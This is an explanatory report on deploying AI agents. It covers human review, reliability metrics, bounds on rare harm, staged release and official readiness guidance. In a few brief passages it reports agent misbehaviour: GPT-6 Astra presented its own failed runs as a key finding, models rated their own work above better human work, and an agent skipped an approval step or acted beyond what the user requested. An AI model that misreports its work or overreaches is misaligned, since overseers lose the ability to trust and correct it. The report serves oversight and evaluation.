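Anyone with enough technical knowledge can recognise a clearly dangerous command, but the user may be the only one who knows whose files they meant. A person could therefore do better than a classifier on the tasks Ji and colleagues wrote, if the prompt showed who owned each file. None of these studies tested people on those tasks.

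Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work may account for part of the gap.

### How the setup and the reviewer change

Wang and colleagues classified 453 of the 695 incidents they studied as low autonomy, where the user took part in every step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent led. All 12 kinds of failure in their taxonomy occurred at both levels, but more autonomy changed the form a failure took. For example, a consulting firm delivered a government report containing invented references that had gone undetected, but someone could still check the document. A coding agent wrote a login check that worked backwards, and the error went live in more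 than 170 apps.

Wang and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to the deployer's configuration. For instance, Operator could not have ordered the eggs if it had only been able to report their prices. An approval step does not guarantee control, since the agent may skip it or inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to decide.

The study compared incident reports and did not run the same agent under different configurations. It acknowledges that all 12 kinds in its taxonomy appeared at both autonomy levels partly because of how the taxonomy was built, from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases. The high-autonomy group includes both users who approved a plan and users who saw only a final summary, so the counts can't show which form of supervision works better.

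*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) examines how supervising agents affects people over time. It builds on the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a system handles more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about the current situation, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. The paper adds that developers who train agents on users' approvals may make this worse. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed plans, training could produce more such plans.

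One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions partway through a task. Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from self-reports. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention falls during a session, but it can't show whether reviewers lose skill over months.

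Wang and colleagues recommend giving reviewers a clear display and a working stop button. Even with these, a reviewer may a year later no longer know the work well enough to use them. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest rotating reviewers and having them regularly do the task without the agent.

### Which decisions to give a person

People are best suited to approving decisions that are few and consequential, and whose effects they can see and have the information to judge. The retailer's staff would get about 480 approval requests per working day if they reviewed all 10,000 refunds. Reviewing only the 3% above $200 would reduce that to about 14, which would take less than an hour and a half at six minutes each.

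| Decision | Best made by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a refund exceeds the price of the order | Ordinary code | The rule is exact and applies to every refund |
| Whether an order contains clearance goods | Ordinary code | The database already holds the answer |
| Whether a coding agent's next command fits the request | A classifier, with stated limits | There are too many commands for a person and no exact rule |
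| Whether to refund $900 for a disputed delivery | A person | The case is rare, costly and a matter of judgement |
| Whether to refund 400 recalled orders | A person, from one list with a total | One decision covers the whole batch |

When a classifier refers an action to a person for approval, the prompt should state what the action would do and why the classifier referred it. Participants in Yan's study approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a model had referred to them. The prompts they saw described each action but didn't recommend a decision.

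Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, even though testers in its experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The recommendation is compatible with that result because the testers were answering routine prompts. An engineer who reviews one database change a week, with its effects listed and a backup ready, has a different task, and the experiment did not measure how well people do it.

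A deployer can measure how often reviewers approve errors by planting known ones, a method Mitchell and colleagues propose. The retailer might add 20 wrong refunds to the cases its staff review, with the harness set never to pay them. If staff approve six, roughly 30% of similar real errors are probably getting through. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results to rate employees. The retailer could instead use the results to decide when reviewers need a break or a clearer display.

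## Measuring whether an agent is reliable

Reviewers miss some errors, so a deployer also needs to know how often the agent makes errors and on which cases. Most tests report only average success, the share of tasks an agent completes, but two agents with the same average can cost a retailer very different amounts.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose an erratic agent has a 90% chance of handling any refund request correctly. A steady agent always fails when the customer paid partly with a gift card, which is the case for a tenth of requests, and handles every other request correctly. Both agents succeed 90% of the time.

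Repeating each task distinguishes an erratic agent, which has an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt, from a steady one, which always completes the same 90% of tasks. The measure pass^k is the share of tasks that an agent completes on all *k* attempts. Over eight attempts, the erratic agent scores 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 0.43, while the steady agent still scores 0.90.

Rabanser and colleagues use a related measure called outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds on a share *p* of its runs of one task scores (2*p* − 1)² on that task, and its outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. It scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every run of every task would have an outcome consistency of 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

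| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Succeeds on all of eight attempts (pass^8) | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Succeeds on at least one of eight attempts (pass@8) | Almost 1 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

The third row shows how pass@k, a common way of reporting results, can favour the wrong agent. Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep the best one, such as searching for a mathematical proof. It doesn't suit refunds, because a retailer can't send several and then choose the correct one.

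Each agent makes about 1,000 mistakes a month on 10,000 requests. At $120 per mistake, that costs the retailer $120,000, twice as much as having staff handle every request. But the retailer can discover the steady agent's gift-card problem with a few test cases and send gift-card orders to staff for $6,000 a month. The agent then handles the other 9,000 requests without error. The retailer can't do the same with the erratic agent, because its mistakes could occur on any kind of request.

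Repetition would help the erratic agent. If the harness ran it three times before each payment and followed the majority, its error rate would fall to 2.8%, provided the runs erred independently. That would still leave 280 mistakes a month, costing $33,600, and would triple the cost of running the model. Repetition would not help the steady agent, because it would misjudge the gift-card orders all three times.

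Real agents show some of both patterns. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated retailer of computer parts. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The failures were not random. For example, three models searched for graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled as one word, and concluded from the empty result that the shop didn't sell them. An agent that makes this mistake once will probably make it again, and the retailer can fix it by making the search tool ignore spaces.

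Other failures had no such simple fix. GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It missed one from a parent whose son had bought something without permission. The package had arrived, and the parent wanted a refund. The agent had read the ticket but did not infer that the item would be returned. A retailer would find it hard to write a rule that catches every such message.

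### Four dimensions and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues studied how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and carmaking assess systems whose failures can kill people. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve measures for agents, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| **Consistency: does the agent behave the same way each time?** | |
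| Outcome | Average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks |
| Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often they use each type of action |
| Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that differ between the sequences of two runs |
| Resources | Falls towards 0 as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| **Robustness: does it cope when conditions change?** | |
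| Faults | Success rate with tool faults, divided by the normal success rate |
| Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool names |
| Wording | The same ratio with paraphrased instructions |
| **Predictability: does its confidence show when it will fail?** | |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Discrimination | The chance that a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure (an AUROC) |
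| Brier score | 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is stated confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| **Safety: how much harm do failures do?** | |
| Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

The three robustness ratios stop at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit if it happens to do better under worse conditions.

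Not every deployer wants a high score on every measure. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time, and that an agent that tries several routes may cope better with obstacles. A retailer might care little whether its agent looks up the purchase or the policy first, but an auditor comparing hundreds of trajectories would find a fixed sequence easier to check.

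Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent that is right 90% of the time states 90% confidence in every refund. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff decide which refunds to check. Another agent, equally accurate, states 99% confidence when it is right and 20% when it is wrong. If staff check the 1,000 refunds with the lowest confidence, they find every error. The handover rule requires both properties because it compares each refund's chance of error with a fixed limit.

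Air Canada's chatbot confidently told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. When he sued, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer. Rabanser and colleagues argue that calibration tests would reveal such misplaced confidence, but the tests would do so only if their questions covered policies the chatbot had got wrong.

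The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only by the Brier score. A model can therefore appear more predictable just by getting more answers right, even though the reliability score is supposed to be separate from accuracy. For example, an agent that always gives its true average success rate as its confidence can't tell its successes from its failures, but its Brier score is 0.76 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.91 if it is right 90% of the time.

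For safety, the formula is:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × expected severity of a violation)

An agent that commits a minor violation (0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a severe one (1.0) in 1% of tasks. At 10,000 refunds a month, the retailer would have 400 minor violations with the first agent or 100 severe ones with the second.

If safety were one of four equally weighted parts of the overall score, those 100 severe violations would lower the score by only 0.0025. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of the average and treat it as a hard constraint, so a good score elsewhere can't offset any decline in safety. But their severity scale gives every high-severity violation the same top weight of 1.0, whether the agent overpaid one customer by $8,000 or deleted the order database.

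### What 15 models showed

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. The first was the airline part of τ-bench, using only the 26 tasks without known faults. The second was GAIA, which has 165 general-assistant tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps.

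Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also gave each agent five paraphrases of each instruction, injected tool faults with 20% probability, and changed the names and formats its tools used. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. An LLM judge then looked for violations and graded their severity.

Over the 24 months between the oldest and newest models, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The individual measures moved differently:

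| Dimension | Finding |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Low for all models, which often failed tasks they could solve on another attempt |
| Robustness | Most models scored close to the maximum with faults and changed formats, but many still stumbled over paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse |
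| Safety | The newest models broke the fewest rules, and severe violations were rare |

Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, possibly because they can solve a task in more ways. Costs also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA's harder tasks, where Gemini models and many Claude models took many more actions. A deployer who budgets from the average cost of a task may therefore find that some runs cost far more.

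Many of the agents treated requests with the same meaning differently depending on their wording. This matters for any agent that deals with customers, because one person may write "end my plan" and another "cancel my subscription". A retailer that tests only with its own staff's phrasing will miss these failures.

The high scores for fault robustness are less reassuring than they look because the faults included timeouts and error messages, which an agent can see. An agent gets no such warning with partial data, which caused the most fabrication in the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues.

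The τ-bench analysis measured safety by checking whether agents blocked unauthorised changes, charged and refunded the correct amounts, verified customers' identity and resisted attempts to get around policy. Wrong amounts, which ordinary code can usually catch, were the most common violation for every model.

The answer key can affect these scores as much as the model does. Almost every agent scored higher on predictability on the 26 clean tasks than on all 50, mainly because calibration improved. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if a faulty key marks its answer wrong. Consistency and robustness did not generally improve on the clean tasks.

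The experiment's design limits what deployers can conclude from it. It used only one harness per benchmark, and another harness could have produced a different profile. The LLM judge may have missed violations or flagged false ones. The researchers also turned off deliberate randomness in word choice for models that allow it, so agents in production may be less consistent than the results suggest.

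Five runs is also a small sample for measuring consistency. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts should score 0, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because chance produces some uneven results. The erratic refund agent would score about 0.71 instead of 0.64. The bias raises erratic agents' scores the most, so the true differences between agents are probably larger than measured.

Finally, all 15 models predate the strongest ones now on sale. The experiment can't show whether the newest models have broken the pattern.

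### Easy questions and real work

More recent tests suggest that there is still a gap between what models can do and what they do every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 544 questions that most people would find easy. In one, the model must look at a photograph of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers correctly across the variants and repeated attempts.

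The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they got every question family right at least once. When they had to be right consistently, they passed 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The least consistent of the 18 models passed 18.6% by that standard, although it too could solve nearly every family on some attempt.

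Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 97% chance of getting each of four independent answers right gets all four right only 89% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that must get every step of a task right, unless it notices its errors and corrects them.

The rates don't apply to ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that at least one of five models got wrong. They also tested single answers without tools or a harness. Still, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. A refund agent that judges photographs of damaged goods could therefore be less reliable than its record on written requests suggests.

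Epoch AI, a research group, tests whether models can do work its staff do, which is closer to what a deployer wants to know. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt per task without human help.

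Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, meaning that their work met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is not the same as doing 65% of the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

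One failure was also hard to spot. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who read only the report.

Epoch repeated the tests in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. A retailer using that index to choose between them would not have seen the 17-point difference. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason to be wary of an agent's assessment of itself.

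These tests measure the quality of a model's work but not its consistency, because a single attempt can't show whether the model would do as well next time. They also covered only a few tasks, all from one organisation. Still, Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making, which Hong and colleagues dropped from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. That is reliable enough for charts because a person can quickly spot a bad one and ask for another, whereas a wrong refund is harder to spot and has already cost money by the time someone notices.

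### What clean test runs can show about rare harm

Suppose the retailer tests its agent on 300 requests and finds no harmful refunds. The true rate of harm could still be well above zero. If each run has a probability *r* of producing a harmful refund, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives approximately 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

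If an agent completes 300 test runs without issuing a harmful refund, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful refunds is 1%. At any higher rate, a test of this size would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful refund. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to establish that. At 10,000 requests a month, a 1% rate would mean 100 harmful refunds a month.

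| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate of harm | Harmful refunds a month at that rate | Staff time to check the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 1,000 | 3 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 30 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 300 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 3,000 hours |

The last column assumes a person spends six minutes checking each run, since an unchecked run can't be counted as clean. An LLM judge would be cheaper but would weaken the bound. If the judge detects only half of all harmful refunds, 300 runs with none detected give an upper bound of 2% instead of 1%. With human checking, a single harmful refund among the 300 runs would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

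Testing alone can't show that a very rare harm is rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by trial that a system meets it would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. A limit enforced in software doesn't depend on such a test in the same way. If the payment service rejects every refund above $200, the retailer needs to test that the rule works but doesn't need to measure how often the agent would try to break it.

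The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the runs are independent, which they often are not. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 60 requests that the agent handled five times each. If it treats each request the same way every time, the repeats add no information, and the retailer has only 60 observations. The bound rises to 5%, or 500 harmful refunds a month. The same problem affects the τ-bench results. A model that completed all five runs of the 26 tasks without a violation would have 130 clean runs, for an apparent bound of 2.3%. Counting only distinct tasks raises it to about 11%.

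The more consistent an agent is across repeated runs of the same case, the less a deployer learns from each repeat, and the more distinct cases the deployer needs to test.

Some errors also occur together. In the earlier example, every refund was wrong after the payment service switched from cents to dollars. To estimate how often bad days like that occur, the retailer has to count days instead of refunds. A month without a bad day covers about 10,000 refunds but only 30 days, so the upper bound on the rate of bad days is still 10%, or three a month.

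The test requests must also resemble the requests the agent will receive. If an engineer writes 300 test cases and forgets clearance goods, the results won't show how the agent handles them, even if it passes every test. A random sample of last month's requests would be better. If 2% of requests involve clearance goods, a random sample of 300 would include about six, and the chance of including none is about 0.2%.

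Even a perfect sample gets out of date, because a new returns policy, a product recall or a different model can suddenly change the error rate. Customers who want to cheat the retailer also look for requests that work and then repeat them, so their requests are not a random sample. Reusing a test also weakens it. If the retailer finds a failure, corrects the agent and runs the same 300 cases again, a clean result may show only that the agent now handles those cases.

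Rabanser and colleagues argue more broadly that engineers can't simply apply the classical definition of reliability to agents. Under that definition, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Applying it requires a clear idea of what counts as a failure, a known mix of demands and a fixed set of operating conditions. But an agent can reach the right result by a forbidden route, receive requests that nobody foresaw and depend on software that keeps changing. The team presents its twelve measures as a practical first step while researchers work on a more formal approach.

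The difficulty is smaller for the refund agent than for a personal assistant that browses the web, because the retailer has records of past requests, a written policy and a short list of tools. It can estimate an error rate for requests like last month's, but that estimate is out of date once the requests, the policy or the tools change.

### Whether better models will make these measures unnecessary

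An agent that completes every task correctly is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully state full confidence every time. One could therefore argue that deployers should wait for more capable models instead of measuring reliability separately. The experiment by Rabanser and colleagues provides some evidence for this view, since newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, and the overall score rose a little.

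Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Below perfect accuracy, two models can be equally accurate and still differ in reliability as much as the erratic and steady refund agents do.

Near-perfect reliability is also harder to reach than a high success rate suggests. An agent with the same chance of success on every task would have to succeed on 99.87% of attempts, failing about once in 800, to reach a pass^8 of 99%. At that rate, the retailer's agent would still make 12 or 13 mistakes a month. The retailer would need several thousand checked runs to know that its agent was this reliable, so it can't use near-perfect reliability as a reason to skip measurement unless someone has already measured it.

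Deployers also tend to give more capable agents more valuable work. Suppose a new model cuts the rate of wrong refunds from 2% to 0.2%, and the retailer then lets it handle refunds ten times as large. The expected loss per refund stays the same, but each mistake costs ten times as much. Mistakes are also a tenth as common, so the retailer needs a test ten times as long to find one.

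## Deciding whether an agent is ready for a high-stakes path

A deployer has to judge readiness separately for each path. A path is a particular agent, with particular tools and permissions, doing one kind of task for one group of people. A retailer's refund agent might be ready to pay $80 refunds but not to settle $5,000 business orders, where a mistake costs far more and the retailer has fewer past cases to test on.

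### Four premises

The argument for letting an agent act on a path has four premises. For the refund agent, the evidence might look like this:

| Premise | What would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests resemble live use | A random sample of recent requests, run with the same harness and tools | A new returns policy, or customers who have learned what the agent accepts |
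| The measured failure rates suit the stakes | Enough distinct, checked cases to put a low upper bound on costly errors | Too few cases, or a faulty answer key |
| Someone will notice the remaining failures in time | Staff quickly find errors that the retailer has planted | Errors that customers have no reason to report, or alerts that nobody reads |
| Failures that nobody notices stay within a limit | The payment service rejects test payments above the cap | Another route to the same money that the cap doesn't cover |

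If the tests don't resemble live use, the measured failure rate is a poor guide to how often the agent will mishandle live refunds, no matter how many cases the retailer ran. A cap in the payment service still limits refunds in that case.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives an example of why realistic tests matter. Google and three Singapore agencies had an agent test chatbots for safety, using prompts based on real attacks that varied in length, language and format. The agent handled different languages and formats well, but it worked from screenshots and had trouble reproducing longer responses accurately, which a test with only short exchanges would have missed.

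The framework also describes how Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, limits payments by the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the authorised limits. The cap limits the total loss, but it can't by itself ensure that each employee gets the right amount.

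### The refund decision

Suppose the retailer's tests show that the agent makes silent errors on 0.5% of requests, makes loud errors on 2%, and hands over 10% to staff. A silent error costs $120, and staff can correct a loud error or take over a case for $6.

| | Requests a month | Cost of each | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 50 | $120 | $6,000 |
| Loud errors | 200 | $6 | $1,200 |
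| Handovers | 1,000 | $6 | $6,000 |
| **Total with the agent** | | | **$13,200** |
| **Staff handle everything** | 10,000 | $6 | **$60,000** |

The agent saves $46,800 a month, not counting the cost of running and maintaining it. It would cost as much as the staff if its silent error rate rose to 4.4%, almost nine times the measured rate.

This calculation assumes the 50 silent errors are unrelated. Suppose an update to the payment tool makes the agent pay twice on half of the 9,000 requests it handles itself. Few customers report the extra payment, so nobody notices until the finance team closes the month's accounts. The 4,500 duplicates cost $540,000, more than 11 months of savings. The $40,000 daily spending cap never takes effect because the agent pays out only about $36,000 a day.

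The agent would still be cheaper on average if the chance of such a fault were below 8.7% a month. But the retailer would have to run the agent for almost three years without a fault of this kind to show with 95% confidence that the chance is that low, and by then it would have changed the agent many times.

Finding the fault sooner is more practical. If staff check ten random payments a day, at a cost of $1,800 a month, they have about a one in 1,000 chance of missing the duplicates on the first day, and the loss falls to about $18,000. The same check would take five or six days on average to find an error that affects 2% of payments, but that error costs only $720 a day, so the loss would be about $4,000. Code that refuses a second refund for the same item would prevent the duplicates, but the daily sample is still useful because it can reveal faults that nobody has written a rule for.

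The retailer therefore needs the agent to cost less than staff on average, and it needs to be able to afford the largest loss that could build up before someone stops the agent.

### What deployers did in 2025

Few deployers had measurements this precise when Pan and colleagues studied them between April and November 2025. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 other systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people to check the output.

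Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark (a set of tasks with known answers). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions in use. The other five built their own benchmarks, and four of those teams used existing material such as logs and support tickets. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with existing software or people doing the same work. Without that comparison, a deployer can't do the calculation comparing $13,200 with $60,000.

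Most of these teams therefore had little evidence about failure rates and relied on limiting what the agents could do and on people noticing errors. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. Three kept them in sandboxes or simulations. In one of those three, the agent rewrote code in a copy of the system, and software had to verify the changes before they went live. Another team built wrapper interfaces, which are simplified tools that the agent uses instead of working with the production systems directly, and which hide how those systems work.

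Teams also released agents to their own employees first, because errors there did less harm and experts were nearby. About 52% of the surveyed systems mainly served employees and 40% served customers. Success with employees doesn't show how an agent will perform with outsiders, some of whom will try to trick it. Stability Solutions, which runs 26 internal agents, recognised this when it built its first agent for outsiders. According to IMDA, its staff vet outsiders' messages before the agent receives them.

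The interviews also show that failures can be hard to notice in time. One team's insurance agent got feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or patients waiting for approval. Teams that used LLM judges sent low-confidence answers to experts and also had people check a random share of the high-confidence ones. Without the random check, no one would review high-confidence errors.

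The percentages may not hold for deployers in general. Pan and colleagues found many participants through their professional networks, most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas, and the study did not cover companies that had already abandoned their agents. The researchers present the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

The ten-step limits may also have changed. Ritchie and colleagues argued that they reflected real gaps in ability, but based this on models from 2025. According to CIO Dive, a June 2026 Cloud Security Alliance report found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. These figures cover one industry and don't include how many steps the agents take alone, so they don't show whether the limits have changed. But agents have reached some high-stakes paths. *FCA's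 Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (Chmiel, 2026) reported that at least ten brokers had connected agents to live client accounts by July 2026.

### Sorting work by path

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells business automation software, decided readiness separately for each type of request to its own IT department. In the account it gave IMDA, it scored every type on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

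- The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. A reviewer audits a sample biweekly.
- For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it.
- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and cut its licence costs by $121,000 a year. The account contains no error rates, so it shows how the company allocated authority but not how well the agent performs. Dayos classes password resets and access requests, which are in the lowest tier, as fully reversible. That tier may be riskier than it looks, because an attacker who tricks the agent into resetting a password could read confidential files before anyone reverses the reset.

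### Staged release

A deployer can collect evidence for the four premises gradually, giving the agent more authority at each stage.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the stage can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Handles past requests on a copy of the systems | How customers would have answered the agent's own questions |
| Shadow running | Proposes decisions on live requests while staff make the real ones | What happens after the agent acts |
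| Small share of live traffic | Handles, for example, 5% of requests by itself | Rare errors, and faults that appear only at high volume |
| Wider authority | Handles more requests, larger amounts or new types of case | How it will behave after the next change |

In a replay, the copy has to show the records as they were when each request arrived. Otherwise the agent might see the refund staff later issued and conclude it has nothing to do. Some past staff decisions may also be wrong, so someone has to examine the cases where the agent and staff disagreed.

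Shadow running covers current requests, including new products and new kinds of fraud. Staff should make their decisions before they see the agent's proposal, because they might otherwise follow it and make the agent look more accurate than it is. This stage saves no labour, but a month of it gives the retailer 10,000 comparisons without risking any money.

At the next stage, the harness should choose the live requests at random. If staff give the agent only easy cases, its error rate will be misleadingly low. A 5% share comes to 500 requests a month, and staff can check all of them in 50 hours.

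The retailer should write down the conditions for promotion before it sees the results. Suppose it will expand the agent's share only if those 500 requests contain at most five silent errors. An agent with a true silent error rate of 0.5% would pass about 96% of the time, while one with a rate of 2% would pass only about 7% of the time. Requiring no errors would be too strict, because the better agent would then pass only 8% of the time.

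A few errors can be enough to justify rollback. One payment above the cap shows that the cap has failed, so the harness should stop the agent immediately. After several errors with the same cause, the retailer might return the agent to shadow running until engineers have fixed the problem and repeated the test. Rollback also requires people who can take over. If the retailer switches off an agent that handles 9,000 requests a month, staff need another 900 hours a month to do the work. IMDA warns that employees may by then have forgotten how to do critical tasks by hand.

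GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, followed a similar path with coding agents. In October 2025, it gave its own employees two agents to use only on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It added Claude Code in April 2026. During this phase, it built central logging and tested a way to connect agents to approved tools. As of May 2026, it was beginning to extend access to developers in other agencies, with vendors and contractors to follow.

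The first phase also led GovTech to change its plan for the second. To reduce approval requests, it let users run agents in a sandbox where some commands don't need approval. GovTech's account doesn't include error rates or a threshold for moving to the second phase, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence for expansion was.

### Changes that reopen the decision

Test results apply to the version of the agent that was tested. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and tests often depend on how a particular model behaves, and that a newer model can break an agent that worked before. Some teams therefore kept old models running alongside new ones. A tool update can also break an agent, even if the model doesn't change, as the duplicate refunds show.

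IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events trigger a new review. Its examples include model updates, changed tools, a new business context, worse performance and new legal requirements. Minor changes, such as refined prompts, can get a lighter review, while a model update or an increase in autonomy may need a full one.

Some prompt changes, however, have large effects. In tests by Yang and colleagues, stating a task's limits made permission checkers much more accurate, so deleting such a statement could presumably lower accuracy by as much. A deployer should therefore classify a change by its effect on test results rather than by how many words it alters.

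Retesting doesn't have to take as long as the first test. The retailer could run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 past requests and have staff examine only the cases where the results differ. If 60 differ, the check takes six hours instead of 300. It won't find errors that both versions make, so the retailer still needs its daily sample.

A deployer that buys an agent may not know when the supplier changes the underlying model. It can ask for advance notice of changes and the option to stay on the old version while it tests the new one. If the supplier refuses, the deployer can limit the agent to paths where an unannounced change couldn't cause a large loss.

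### Official and professional criteria

IMDA's framework comes closest to a readiness test. Under it, deployers consider how much harm a mistake could do, based on factors such as access to sensitive data, permission to change records and whether someone can undo the action. They then consider what makes a mistake more likely, including complex tasks, greater autonomy and exposure to outside content. The framework recommends enforcing limits in software rather than through prompt instructions, and refusing an action by default if nobody is available to approve it. After testing and limiting the agent, the deployer decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The framework sets no numerical threshold, so two companies could follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

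OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance, takes a narrower approach with its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the most critical security risks developed with more than 100 contributors. It also recommends "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This extends the principle of least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, to how much it can decide alone. One entry on the list covers cascading failures, which Auth0, a company that sells login software, describes as a single fault spreading and growing across a network of agents. Deployers can use the list to look for threats they have missed, but it can't show whether an agent misreads clearance codes too often.

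US guidance is less complete. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. (Federal agencies now have to use "super intelligence" as the term for AI in general.) The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to deployers. They include least privilege, a way to stop an agent quickly, drills, and checks that containment works before an agent resumes. These would support a deployer's claim that it can limit a failure and roll back safely. The agencies also recommend setting criteria for near misses, so the retailer would record the 3 a.m. command to cancel every refund even though nothing was lost.

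NIST, the US standards agency, also plans two sets of security controls for deployed agents, one for single agents and one for groups of agents working together. As of 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) listed an early draft for predictive AI but none for agents. There is also little guidance on how to monitor AI systems after release. The NIST report *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes practitioners' repeated requests for it. Deployers therefore have to work out largely for themselves how to show that someone will notice a failure in time.

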